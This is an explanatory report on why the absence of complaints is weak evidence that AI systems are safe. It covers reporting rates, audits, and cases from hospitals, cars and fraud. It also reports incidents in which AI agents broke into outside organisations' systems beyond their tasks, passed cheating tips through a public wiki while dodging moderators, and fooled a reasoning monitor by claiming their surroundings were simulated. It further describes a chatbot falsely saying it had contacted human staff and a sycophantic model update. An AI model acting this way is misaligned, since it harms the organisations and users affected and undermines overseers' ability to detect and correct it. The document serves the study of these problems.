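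The two rates are hard to compare because Opus relied on different signs for each. It usually identified distorted actions by the user's regret, so the 0.018 per cent rate mostly counts people who noticed that something had gone wrong and told Claude. That rate leaves out anyone who lost a friend after sending a message and never suspected the wording. Opus usually identified distorted beliefs by the user's agreement, such as "you've opened my eyes", so the 0.048 per cent rate mostly counts people who had not noticed. Dividing one rate by the other would therefore not give the noticing probability, p_n.

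Sharma and colleagues think both rates are probably lower bounds, and they warn that a lack of such signs does not mean that no harm occurred. Some people regret following advice but never tell the chatbot, and others never realise that the advice changed what they did. Opus also processed each conversation separately, so it could not connect advice in one conversation with regret expressed in a later one.

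Opus detected no cases of distorted value judgements in the December sample, but this result, like an absence of complaints, tells us very little about how many there were. For beliefs and actions, the researchers had found a handful of real examples among conversations that users had rated, and they adjusted their instructions to Opus until its answers matched their own judgement. They found no such example for value judgements, so they could not test whether Opus would recognise one. They argue that false alarms must be rare, since a classifier prone to them would have flagged many more conversations. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many real cases Opus missed.

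### How users rated these conversations

Claude's users can rate a conversation thumbs up or thumbs down, which gives them a simple way to complain. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the thumbs-up rate for each kind of distortion with the rate for all rated conversations.

Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than average, for all three kinds of distortion. Approval was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted value judgements that were not their own, but it stayed above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

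A developer that searched its low ratings for signs of harm would find some of the people who regretted a message, but few of those who had come to believe that the police were stalking them, because they were pleased with the conversation. Laboratory participants also preferred a flattering chatbot, but the users here were rating conversations about their own lives, and some appeared to have already acted on their new beliefs.

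The high ratings may have other explanations. Users rate the whole conversation, so they may have liked its tone or some other help from Claude. Nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. Opus could also be wrong about which beliefs were false, since it cannot check whether a partner whom Claude called abusive really is. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may want a chatbot to make decisions for them, but argue that if users had noticed these problems and disliked them, the ratings should have shown it.

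We can't estimate the reporting probability, p_r, from the ratings because they come only from people who chose to rate. Anthropic notes that people are more likely to rate a conversation that was especially helpful or especially bad. We would need to know what fraction of the people who regretted an action clicked a rating button.

Changes over time are also difficult to interpret. Moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common in the rated conversations, rising sharply around June 2025. A shift toward riskier subjects does not fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Another possible explanation is that as models improve, users have fewer simple failures to complain about, so conversations that distort beliefs make up a larger share of the feedback even if there are no more of them than before. Sharma and colleagues could not separate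 this explanation from others, such as people becoming more willing to discuss their troubles with Claude.

Outsiders can't easily repeat the study, because only Anthropic has the conversations. But the researchers published their instructions to the classifiers, so another company could run the same analysis on its own chatbot's conversations. They expect the rates to vary between companies, because the models and users differ.

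### Signs of distress and complaints to a regulator

OpenAI has published figures on ChatGPT that resemble an independent count of harm. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same person can be in both groups.

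OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* multiplied the two figures to get about 560,000 people a week with signs of psychosis or mania. The same calculation gives 1.2 million people a week with indicators of suicidal planning or intent.

The number of complaints is much smaller. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, accepts complaints from the public about companies. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* reports that a freedom of information request for a year of complaints about ChatGPT produced 93. Many had nothing to do with mental health, such as those from people who could not cancel a subscription or had been cheated by a fake ChatGPT site. One person burned their skin after following ChatGPT's instructions for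 cleaning a washing machine. Gizmodo printed eight examples under the heading of mental health but did not say how many of the 93 were on that subject.

FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes a similar request, which produced roughly 200 complaints about the major AI companies combined. These also cover every subject, including usage limits and unanswered support requests. One person in the released file had accidentally deleted an account and could not get it back (FedScoop, 2025).

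Dividing the complaints by the 560,000 would not give a reporting rate, because the 560,000 is not a count of harms. Distress exists in every society, as OpenAI points out, so a service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are psychotic or suicidal for reasons unrelated to AI. ChatGPT may have helped some of them, made no difference to others and made others worse. Only those it made worse could have had a harm to report, and we can't tell from OpenAI's figures how many there are.

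The two published figures are compatible with very different amounts of harm, depending on the share of the 560,000 for whom ChatGPT made things worse. If that share was one in a thousand, ChatGPT would have harmed 560 people in a single week, about six times as many as complained to the FTC about anything in a year. If it was one in a million, we would expect ChatGPT to have harmed about one person every two weeks.

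The figures also cover different populations and periods. OpenAI counted users worldwide, whereas most people outside the United States have no reason to write to the FTC. It counted them by the week, and the same person may show signs of distress for months. Some of the users it flagged may not have been in distress. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and when a condition is this rare, even a low rate of false alarms can account for a large share of the people flagged. If, hypothetically, its system wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of users, about five in seven of those flagged would be false alarms.

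The rate of bad replies to people in distress would be closer to a harm rate. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65 per cent in conversations about serious mental health problems, but it doesn't say how common such replies were in ordinary use before or after. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the updated model met the standards 92 per cent of the time and its predecessor 27 per cent. OpenAI picked those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. A reply can also fall short of the standards without hurting anyone.

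The complaints, which neither news organisation could verify, are more useful as descriptions of how reporting can fail. A woman in Utah wrote that ChatGPT was telling her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication and that his parents were dangerous. She said she had not contacted OpenAI because she could not find a phone number. Someone other than the user noticed the problem, and to report it she had to know that a government agency might listen.

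In another complaint, from Pennsylvania, a paying user with dangerously high blood pressure had asked ChatGPT to save several hours of writing. ChatGPT said that it had passed the problem to human staff and was contacting them every hour, so the user waited for help. According to the complaint, it later said that it had contacted nobody. If this is accurate, the user reasonably believed that OpenAI had received a complaint when it had not, and people in that position might never file a real one.

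Staff who read complaints may also dismiss people who are ill. One person in North Carolina told the FTC that ChatGPT had stolen their "soulprint". This sounds like a delusion, and a delusion that grew during weeks of conversation with a chatbot is a harm that a regulator might want to know about. The FTC does not respond to each complaint, but a spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency uses complaints to decide where to investigate and to warn consumers about trends.

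### Crashes that a car does not report

Automatically collected data can avoid some of these problems, because nobody has to notice a harm, trace it to the company responsible or complain. Tesla's cars, for example, send the company data about crashes and distance travelled, known as telemetry. This could provide an independent count of crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, but telemetry has gaps too.

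In April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot and reported that Tesla did not know about every crash involving the system, even severe ones. A car could send data only if it had a mobile signal and the crash had not damaged its antenna. Tesla received data mainly about crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt tensioner. NHTSA noted that airbags went off in only 18 per cent of the crashes that US police recorded in 2021.

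If Teslas resemble other cars in this respect, a company that relied on airbag signals would miss more than four in five of the crashes that police know about. With d at 0.18, the upper bound on the crash rate after a period without signals would be between five and six times the bound given by the rule of three. The damaged antennas are a separate and worse problem because the most violent crashes are the most likely to destroy the equipment that should report them, so, as with Wald's missing aircraft, the worst cases are the most likely to be missing from the data.

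NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems soon after learning of them. In August 2025, it opened an inquiry into why Tesla had submitted many reports several months late. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The most recent months look safer than they were until late reports arrive.

### Harms that hospital staff do not record

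Hospitals provide a benchmark for the reporting step because doctors and nurses are trained to recognise harm and their employers expect them to record it. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), the inspector general of the US health department had clinicians review the October 2018 records of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people. The clinicians looked for harm that patients had suffered during their care, and the inspector general then asked the hospitals which of these events their own systems had captured.

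Hospitals had missed half of the harm events. In many cases, staff had not regarded what happened as harm, or the hospital did not normally record events of that type. Because hospitals defined harm narrowly, everyone on a ward could know about a patient's injury without thinking to report it. Hospitals seldom investigated the events they did capture.

An earlier audit by the same office, published in 2012, found that hospitals' incident reporting systems missed 86 per cent of harm events. Staff did not think they should report 62 per cent of all events, and another 25 per cent were of a kind they usually reported but had not this time. (The two add up to 87 because of rounding.) Hospitals may have improved since then, although part of the difference could come from what each audit counted as capturing an event.

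These reasons matter for chatbots because they have more to do with what people think is worth reporting than with the effort of reporting it. A simpler form would help the nurse who forgot to report a fall, but not a nurse who sees a drug reaction as an ordinary part of treatment, or a user who expects chatbots to give wrong answers. A developer could instead tell people which events to report and give examples.

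Chatbot users probably report fewer than half of the harms they suffer, because they have neither the training nor the duty to report that hospital staff have. But some chatbot harms, such as deleted files, are easier to recognize than harm from medical treatment, which can be hard to distinguish from the patient's existing illness.

### Fraud victims who do not complain

The FTC has also surveyed the public about fraud, and the people surveyed are in a position closer to that of an ordinary user. Interviewers ask a sample of adults whether specific things have happened to them, such as paying for a product that never arrived. They then ask the victims whether they complained and to whom, so they can find people who never contacted any authority.

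The economist Keith Anderson analysed the answers in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (2021). Only 4.8 per cent of victims had complained to a government body or to the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles disputes between customers and companies. Victims who had lost more money were more likely to complain.

These people could describe what had happened to them and mostly knew who had taken their money, so 4.8 per cent is a rough estimate of p_r for official channels. The medicines example assumed 5 per cent. Using 4.8 per cent instead raises the upper bound after a million conversations without a complaint only from 600 harms to 625. The example's other two factors, p_n and p_a, still lack such evidence.

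An unhappy chatbot user may be more likely to complain than a fraud victim, because she can click a button without leaving the page and has no reason to feel ashamed. But she may be less likely to write to an authority, since she has usually lost no money and may not know that any authority is interested. The survey also can't count victims who don't know they were deceived, such as someone who bought a worthless health supplement and believes it works.

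### Do quieter organisations do less harm?

If complaints and incident reports tracked harm closely, organisations with fewer of them would be safer. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang's *Passenger-Mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000) tested a similar idea using large US airlines in the 1990s. It compared each airline's rate of non-fatal incidents and accidents with its *mortality risk*, the chance of dying in a crash on one of its flights chosen at random.

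Airlines with more non-fatal events tended to have a slightly lower risk of death, possibly because careful airlines record more of what goes wrong and learn from it. But there were few airlines to compare, and fatal crashes are so rare that one or two can change an airline's position completely. The result is decent evidence that a low incident count did not identify the safest airlines, but only weak evidence that a high count is a sign of safety.

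Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) describes a clearer example from hospitals. She studied eight hospital units and expected those with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer mistakes with medicines. Instead, they had higher rates of detected errors. She explained this by suggesting that nurses in those units felt able to discuss mistakes, while nurses elsewhere hid them for fear of punishment. The sample was small, but her interpretation also drew on visits by a researcher who did not know the error rates and found large differences in how openly people in the units talked about mistakes.

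A larger study of English hospitals supports the part about openness. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data in acute hospitals* (Hutchinson and colleagues, 2009) found that hospitals with higher reporting rates also had better results on staff survey questions about safety culture and incident reporting, so staff at hospitals with few reports were more likely to feel unable to speak up. Reporting rates had no apparent relationship with death rates, after adjustment for the kinds of patients each hospital treated. But death rates are a crude measure of safety, because most patients who die in hospital do not die of mistakes.

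Staff who report an incident are often describing their own work or a colleague's, so fear can keep them quiet. Customers and patients have less to fear because they are complaining about someone else, and their complaints sometimes correlate with harm. William Cooper and colleagues (2017) studied more than 32,000 patients who had operations at seven American medical centres. Patients whose surgeons had drawn the most complaints from earlier patients had about 14 per cent more complications than those whose surgeons had drawn the fewest.

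That comparison works because the surgeons practised in similar institutions, where patients had similar ways to complain. NHTSA warns against comparing car makers that learn of crashes in different ways. A manufacturer whose cars send back crash data will learn of more crashes than one that waits for owners to get in touch, so it will report more even if its cars are equally safe. The same problem arises when comparing two chatbots whose complaint buttons are in different places.

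## Incidents that drew no complaint and incidents that complaints revealed

Surveys and log reviews suggest how many harms go unreported, while individual incidents show how a report gets lost and how long the harm then stays hidden. In 2026, several AI companies found that their models had entered outside organisations' computer systems during training or testing. Those organisations had not agreed to take part, and some did not know anything had happened.

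The table below compares these incidents with an older case from health care and two chatbot faults that users reported quickly. The delay is the time from the start of the harm until somebody traced it to the AI system.

| Case | Harm began | Who first noticed, and when | When somebody traced it to the AI | Delay | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models in outside organisations' systems (four incidents) | One in January 2026, the others from April | Anthropic, 24 July (three incidents) and August (the fourth) | At the same time | Up to 4 months; about 7 for the fourth | Noticing |
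| Gemini in three companies' systems | May 2026 | Unclear; a testing firm told Google in late July | By late July | 2 to 3 months | Unclear, probably noticing |
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | OpenAI, by 12 August | At the same time | Up to 54 days | Noticing |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 9 or 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 19 or 20 July, by OpenAI | 8 to 11 days | Attribution |
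| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | 24 May 2026 | A moderator, 2 June, who treated it as spam | 4 September in public; earlier inside OpenAI | 103 days in public | Attribution |
| Health-care algorithm that favoured white patients | By 2013 | Researchers, who published in October 2019 | At the same time | About 6 years | Noticing |
| Flattering ChatGPT update | 24 April 2025 | Users, within days | At once | 3 days at most | None |
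| Faults in Claude's answers | 5 August 2025 | Users, in early August | At once by users; about 4 weeks later by Anthropic | Days for users, 4 weeks for Anthropic | None, but Anthropic was slow to recognise the pattern |

### Breaches that the victims missed

An AI *agent* is a model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by searching the web and running programs. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

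The breach happened between four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, and Services Australia, which runs Medicare and Centrelink, did not notice it. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and testing runs, but the company did not email Services Australia until 10 September. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

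Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without his company's email. He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it was better to tell people early, even with partial information.

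OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, and nobody at Services Australia saw it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness in its system on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived. A member of the public who had noticed the breach and written to the same address might have waited at least as long.

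Even after the breach became international news, the Australian Federal Police had started no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics. A count of police reports would therefore have shown no harm.

The harm in this case may have been small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Albanese later described the breach as minor. An intruder that does not sell, publish or destroy anything leaves little for its victim to notice. But organisations sometimes fail to notice serious breaches too, as Anthropic's incidents show.

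Anthropic hired an outside firm, Irregular, to build some of the tests of its models' hacking skills. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies inside a closed simulation, but a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest run was in April.

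The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic had identified all three incidents by the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it could reach had neither detected the activity nor contacted Anthropic. Elsewhere in the account, Anthropic states without qualification that the affected organisations had not detected the activity, although it was still trying to reach the third organisation.

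One of the three was a security company, so even experts could fail to notice. In the same incident, automatic checks at a public software library removed a malicious package about an hour after the model had uploaded it. But nobody seems to have traced the package to Anthropic as a result, and Anthropic later had to tell the library's staff where it had come from. In another of the incidents, Anthropic later assessed that a model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

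Anthropic's own search was incomplete too, missing a set of test runs that also had internet access. In one of them, from January, an early version of another Claude model broke into real systems. Anthropic found that incident in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

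An audit, like a complaint channel, can miss incidents. Anthropic tested an automatic monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the incident with the software package. The model had argued in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted the argument. If a developer relies on such monitors for its independent count of harm, the count may leave out cases in which a model's reasoning wrongly justifies its actions.

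Google's model Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, also during exercises run by Irregular. Irregular says it told the relevant laboratories in late July, and Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, as Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Google said it had contacted the affected companies. Neither firm's published statements show whether any of those companies had noticed or complained before then, so we can say only that no complaint is known.

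Google did not disclose the incidents until The Wall Street Journal asked about them. It thought disclosure unnecessary because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time after recognising that the company was real. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, Google compared the episode to a "bug bounty", in which security researchers look for weaknesses and report them to the owner. The comparison leaves out that for at least two months Google did not know about the weaknesses and so could not report them.

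### An attack by an unknown model

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, noticed when agents attacked its systems in July. Its own AI tools helped detect and investigate the attack, and it disclosed the breach on 16 July. It could tell that autonomous agents were responsible, but wrote that the language model behind them was "still not known" (quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*).

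OpenAI publicly acknowledged on 21 July that the agents were its own. Accounts differ on when the attack began. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) dates the agents' entry into Hugging Face's servers to 9 July, while OpenAI's later technical report dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. People familiar with the investigation told reporters that OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

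In early July, OpenAI discovered that its agents were leaving messages for one another, and it tried to stop them. But it apparently did not know that they had gone on to attack another company until Hugging Face disclosed the breach. To see the whole incident, each company needed both Hugging Face's evidence of an attack by an unknown model and OpenAI's evidence of misbehaviour by its own models.

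An ordinary complaint form would have been little use here, because Hugging Face didn't know which developer's form to fill in. Its public announcement reached every developer, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents three or four days later. A regulator that collects reports about all AI systems could alert every developer on behalf of victims who have no audience. It would still depend on the responsible developer to check its logs and admit what it found.

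The announcement also led to the discovery of other incidents. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Irregular notified the laboratories about its faulty exercises the same month. Outside researchers started looking for stray agents on the open web, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing its past runs. Hugging Face may therefore have exposed a series of harms that nobody else had noticed. If it had missed the attack too, the record for the first half of 2026 might still look clean.

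### Wiki edits that looked like spam

The outside researchers, who call themselves the Nightingale collective, found that OpenAI's agents had been using DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming, as a message board. The agents, which were supposed to be completing research tasks, shared answers and tips for cheating. Willison (2026) summarises the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

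The agents began posting lists of links on 24 May. On 2 June, a human moderator noticed the posts and removed them as spam. Two weeks later, the activity rose to about 13,000 edits in a week. While a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, the agents posted backup copies under names beginning with ZZZ. The edits stopped on 22 June, except for a brief burst in early July. The researchers published their findings on 4 September.

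Someone had therefore noticed the harm within ten days without recognising what it was. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. These names look like an obvious clue only in hindsight, because anyone can choose such a name and a moderator of a quiet wiki has probably seen plenty of spam from accounts with odd names. Moderators can also delete spam themselves, so they have less reason to complain.

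OpenAI may have known about the wiki long before the public did. The researchers found that people or entities linked to OpenAI web addresses had visited the site, and that the agents' activity stopped abruptly afterwards. They inferred that OpenAI employees had probably found the agents and shut them down, which would mean the company knew in June. Reuters separately reported, citing two unnamed people, that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before the researchers published but had kept it quiet.

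One source is an inference from web traffic and the other is anonymous, so neither is conclusive. But OpenAI did not say when it learned of the incident. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki but would not say when the report arrived.

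Outsiders can't tell whether a company has found no incidents or has found some and not disclosed them. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least four weeks before it told Services Australia, and Google knew about the Gemini incidents for about seven weeks before it confirmed them publicly. If none of the organisations involved had complained during those weeks, either company could truthfully have said that it knew of no complaints from them. Anyone relying on a company's complaint count should therefore also ask what the company's own monitoring has found.

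The Australian government has accepted recommendations for mandatory reporting, within a set time, of breaches and other harms caused by AI. HeadTopics reports that companies that come forward promptly would receive some protection from penalties. Such a rule would reduce the gap between what a company knows and what it tells the public, but it could not reveal harms that the company has not found.

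Evidence of a harm can be public for months without reaching anyone who understands it. Researchers continued to find other sites that agents had reached. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a chemistry wiki, built by a high school teacher, that agents had edited close to 30 times between May and July. Agents had also requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, which left traces in a public log.

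### A harm that no patient could see

An attentive reader might notice unusual entries in a web log, but in an older case the harm could be seen only by comparing thousands of people. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues (2019) studied commercial software that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. The software gave each patient a risk score. At the hospital they studied, it automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3 per cent for a programme of extra help, such as more attention from nurses.

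The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost and used that prediction to measure how ill the patient was. But the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have more difficulty getting care. The software therefore gave Black patients lower scores than white patients who were just as ill.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients, using records from 2013 to 2015. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those selected, but would have made up 46.5 per cent if the software had treated equally ill patients alike.

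A woman who missed out on the programme would have known that she was ill, but she might not have known that the programme existed, let alone that software had scored her too low to enter it. Even if she had known her score, neither she nor her doctor could have recognised it as unfair without the scores and medical records of many other patients. For this harm p_n was close to zero, so clearer complaint forms would have made almost no difference.

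After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It worked with them on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent. The manufacturer could therefore have found the problem without a complaint, but it had not made the comparison. Jakesch and colleagues also had to compare groups to detect the influence of their writing assistants. To detect this type of harm, a developer has to make such comparisons itself or give outsiders the data to do so.

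### Two faults that users reported

Complaints can reveal a fault faster than a company's own tests. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that two days of monitoring, which included user feedback, had made it clear by Sunday, 27 April, that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

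Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the few users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion, and it released the update anyway.

User feedback had also helped to cause the fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which favoured flattering answers, and it believed this had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. Other feedback, mostly posts from people who found the answers absurd or alarming, led OpenAI to withdraw the update.

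Users complained quickly because the change was sudden. Anyone who had used ChatGPT the previous week could compare its new answers with its old ones, and strangers on social media could confirm that theirs had changed too. If OpenAI had made the model slightly more flattering each month for a year, each user would have seen much less difference from one week to the next.

Anthropic took longer to act on complaints about Claude in August and September 2025. Anthropic's report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the trouble to three faults in the equipment and software that run the model. The first began on 5 August and initially sent about 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. The other two appeared on 25 and 26 August, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

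Users began to report worse answers in early August. Anthropic says it could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback, and opened an investigation in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. A routine change on 29 August had sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the first fault affected 16 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. Anthropic corrected the fault on 4 September, but the correction took longer to reach all customers.

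A hypothetical calculation shows why the early complaints were hard to see. Suppose that users normally complain about 1 request in 1,000, and that the fault adds a 1 in 200 chance of a complaint to each request it affects. When it affects 0.8 per cent of requests, the number of complaints rises by

0.008 × 0.005 ÷ 0.001 = 4 per cent,

which could easily be chance. When it affects 16 per cent, complaints rise by 80 per cent, and somebody will probably investigate. The fault's effect on each affected user is the same in both cases.

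Anthropic's tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The complaints were therefore the best evidence it had, but they described a confusing mixture of symptoms. Users had completed all three steps in the chain by noticing the harm, tracing it to Claude and reporting it. Anthropic still took several weeks to work out that the complaints were about real faults rather than ordinary dissatisfaction.

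In both cases the people who complained used the product. They knew its name, used it often enough to notice a change and had somewhere to post about it. None of this was true of the patients with low risk scores. The organisations breached in 2026 had no connection to the model that entered their systems and, at the time, no reason to suspect that an AI company was involved.

### What a list of cases leaves out

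The table includes only incidents that somebody eventually discovered. The number of undiscovered incidents could be small or very large, and the table cannot be used to estimate it, just as Wald could not tell from the returning aircraft how the missing ones had been lost. Cases can prove that silence sometimes fails as evidence of safety, but not how often it fails.

We know of too few cases to estimate how often organisations notice that an AI model has entered their systems before the developer tells them. We know whether this happened for four of the organisations that AI models entered in 2026. Hugging Face noticed first, while Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached did not. Even if these four were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the rate of one in four would run from under 1 per cent to about 81 per cent.

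These incidents are not a random sample. The Hugging Face attack is included because the company noticed it, and the others because a developer searched its records and published what it found. Companies choose where to search and what to publish, and outsiders can rarely check. When OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face attack, it limited them to roughly the week around the breach, Nolan reports. Most of the known cases also come from companies that keep detailed logs of what their agents do, so there may be more undiscovered harm where nobody keeps logs.

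News coverage also skews which incidents become known, because reporters are more likely to cover a rogue agent in a government portal than a chatbot that gave someone slightly wrong pension advice. The incidents of 2026 are therefore poor evidence about ordinary chatbot use, where the harms, the people affected and the chances of noticing are all different.

OpenAI could provide a much better estimate of how often organisations notice breaches by agents. By the time of the Australian hearing, it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of cybersecurity incidents in which its agents had acted in unintended ways. It was also spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for further incidents with AI models. If it asked the organisations whether they had noticed the incidents before OpenAI told them, and published the answers, the estimate would be based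 on a hundred cases instead of four.

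## Estimating the share of harms that would be reported

A simple audit would be to ask those organisations what they had noticed. An auditor starts with an independent count of harms, then checks how many of them people had noticed or complained about. A developer needs this information because the number of complaints depends on both the harm rate and d, the share of harms that would be reported, so it can't be used alone to estimate either.

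### Audits of conversations and users

To estimate d, the share of a chatbot's harms that are reported, a developer can take a random sample of conversations, have experts pick out the harmful ones, and search the complaint record for each. If the experts find 200 harmful conversations and 8 of them led to complaints, d is about 8/200, or 4 per cent.

Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, estimated this share for 14 Dutch hospitals. Nurses screened 5,375 patient records from 2004 for warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre, and doctors reviewed the records that had any. The doctors found 498 adverse events, which are injuries caused by a patient's care rather than by the illness. The researchers then looked for each event in the hospitals' informal complaints, formal complaints,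 legal claims and staff incident reports. Only 18 of the 498 events (3.6 per cent) appeared in any of them. Allowing for chance, the true share could be from about 2 to 6 per cent.

The result depended heavily on how the researchers matched events to reports. Seventy of the events happened to patients who were the subject of a report, so matching by patient alone would have given 14 per cent. But most of those reports were about something else. For example, a family might complain about how doctors spoke to a patient without knowing that he had received the wrong dose. A developer that counts every complaint from a harmed user, whatever it is about, will overestimate d.

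The 3.6 per cent may not apply to ordinary patients, because the sample deliberately included many who had died. It also includes staff reports, and staff had reported ten of the 18 events, so the figure for complaints from patients and relatives alone is lower. Even with staff reports included, 3.6 per cent is far below the share of harm events that American hospitals captured, perhaps partly because the American auditors asked hospitals what they had captured, while the Dutch researchers searched for the reports themselves.

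Auditing a chatbot is harder because the harms are rarer. If one conversation in 10,000 causes harm, reviewers would have to read about two million conversations to find 200 harms. Anthropic used AI models to read the conversations in its study of Claude. Using models makes such an audit affordable, but the audit misses any harms they fail to detect.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. In 79 per cent of the failures they identified, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. When they replaced the chatbots' answers with answers from three newer models, there were far fewer failures, but the vast majority were still invisible in this sense. If only people who showed some sign of a problem ever complained, d could not be more than 21 per cent. It would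 probably be much lower, since people who tell a chatbot it is wrong usually don't also file a complaint. However, some users who give no sign in the conversation may still notice the mistake, then or later, and could report it.

Many harms also begin after the conversation ends. A transcript can show that the medicines chatbot approved a dangerous combination but not whether the person took it and became ill. To find out, the developer could contact a random sample of users a few weeks later, ask about their health, and have a pharmacist investigate any illness. But the people who don't reply may include those who stopped using the chatbot because it harmed them and those who are too ill to answer.

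Auditing a random sample gives a developer a direct estimate of the harm rate, but audits are expensive. An estimate of d helps the developer interpret complaints in the months between audits. The developer has to assume that d stays the same, which may be wrong if the users change or someone moves the complaint button.

An audit may also find 200 harms and no complaints about any of them. The rule of three then puts d below 1.5 per cent, but d could still be zero. To get an upper bound on the harm rate from a later period without complaints, we need a lower bound on d, and this audit doesn't supply one.

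### Capture–recapture

The audits described so far assume that reviewers find every harm in their sample, or at least a representative selection. Biologists can estimate how many animals two searches both missed. They catch some fish in a lake, tag them and put them back, then later catch some more and count the tags. If a tenth of the second catch has tags, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

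Let n₁ be the size of the first catch, n₂ the size of the second, and m the number of fish in both. The estimated total is then

n₁ × n₂ / m

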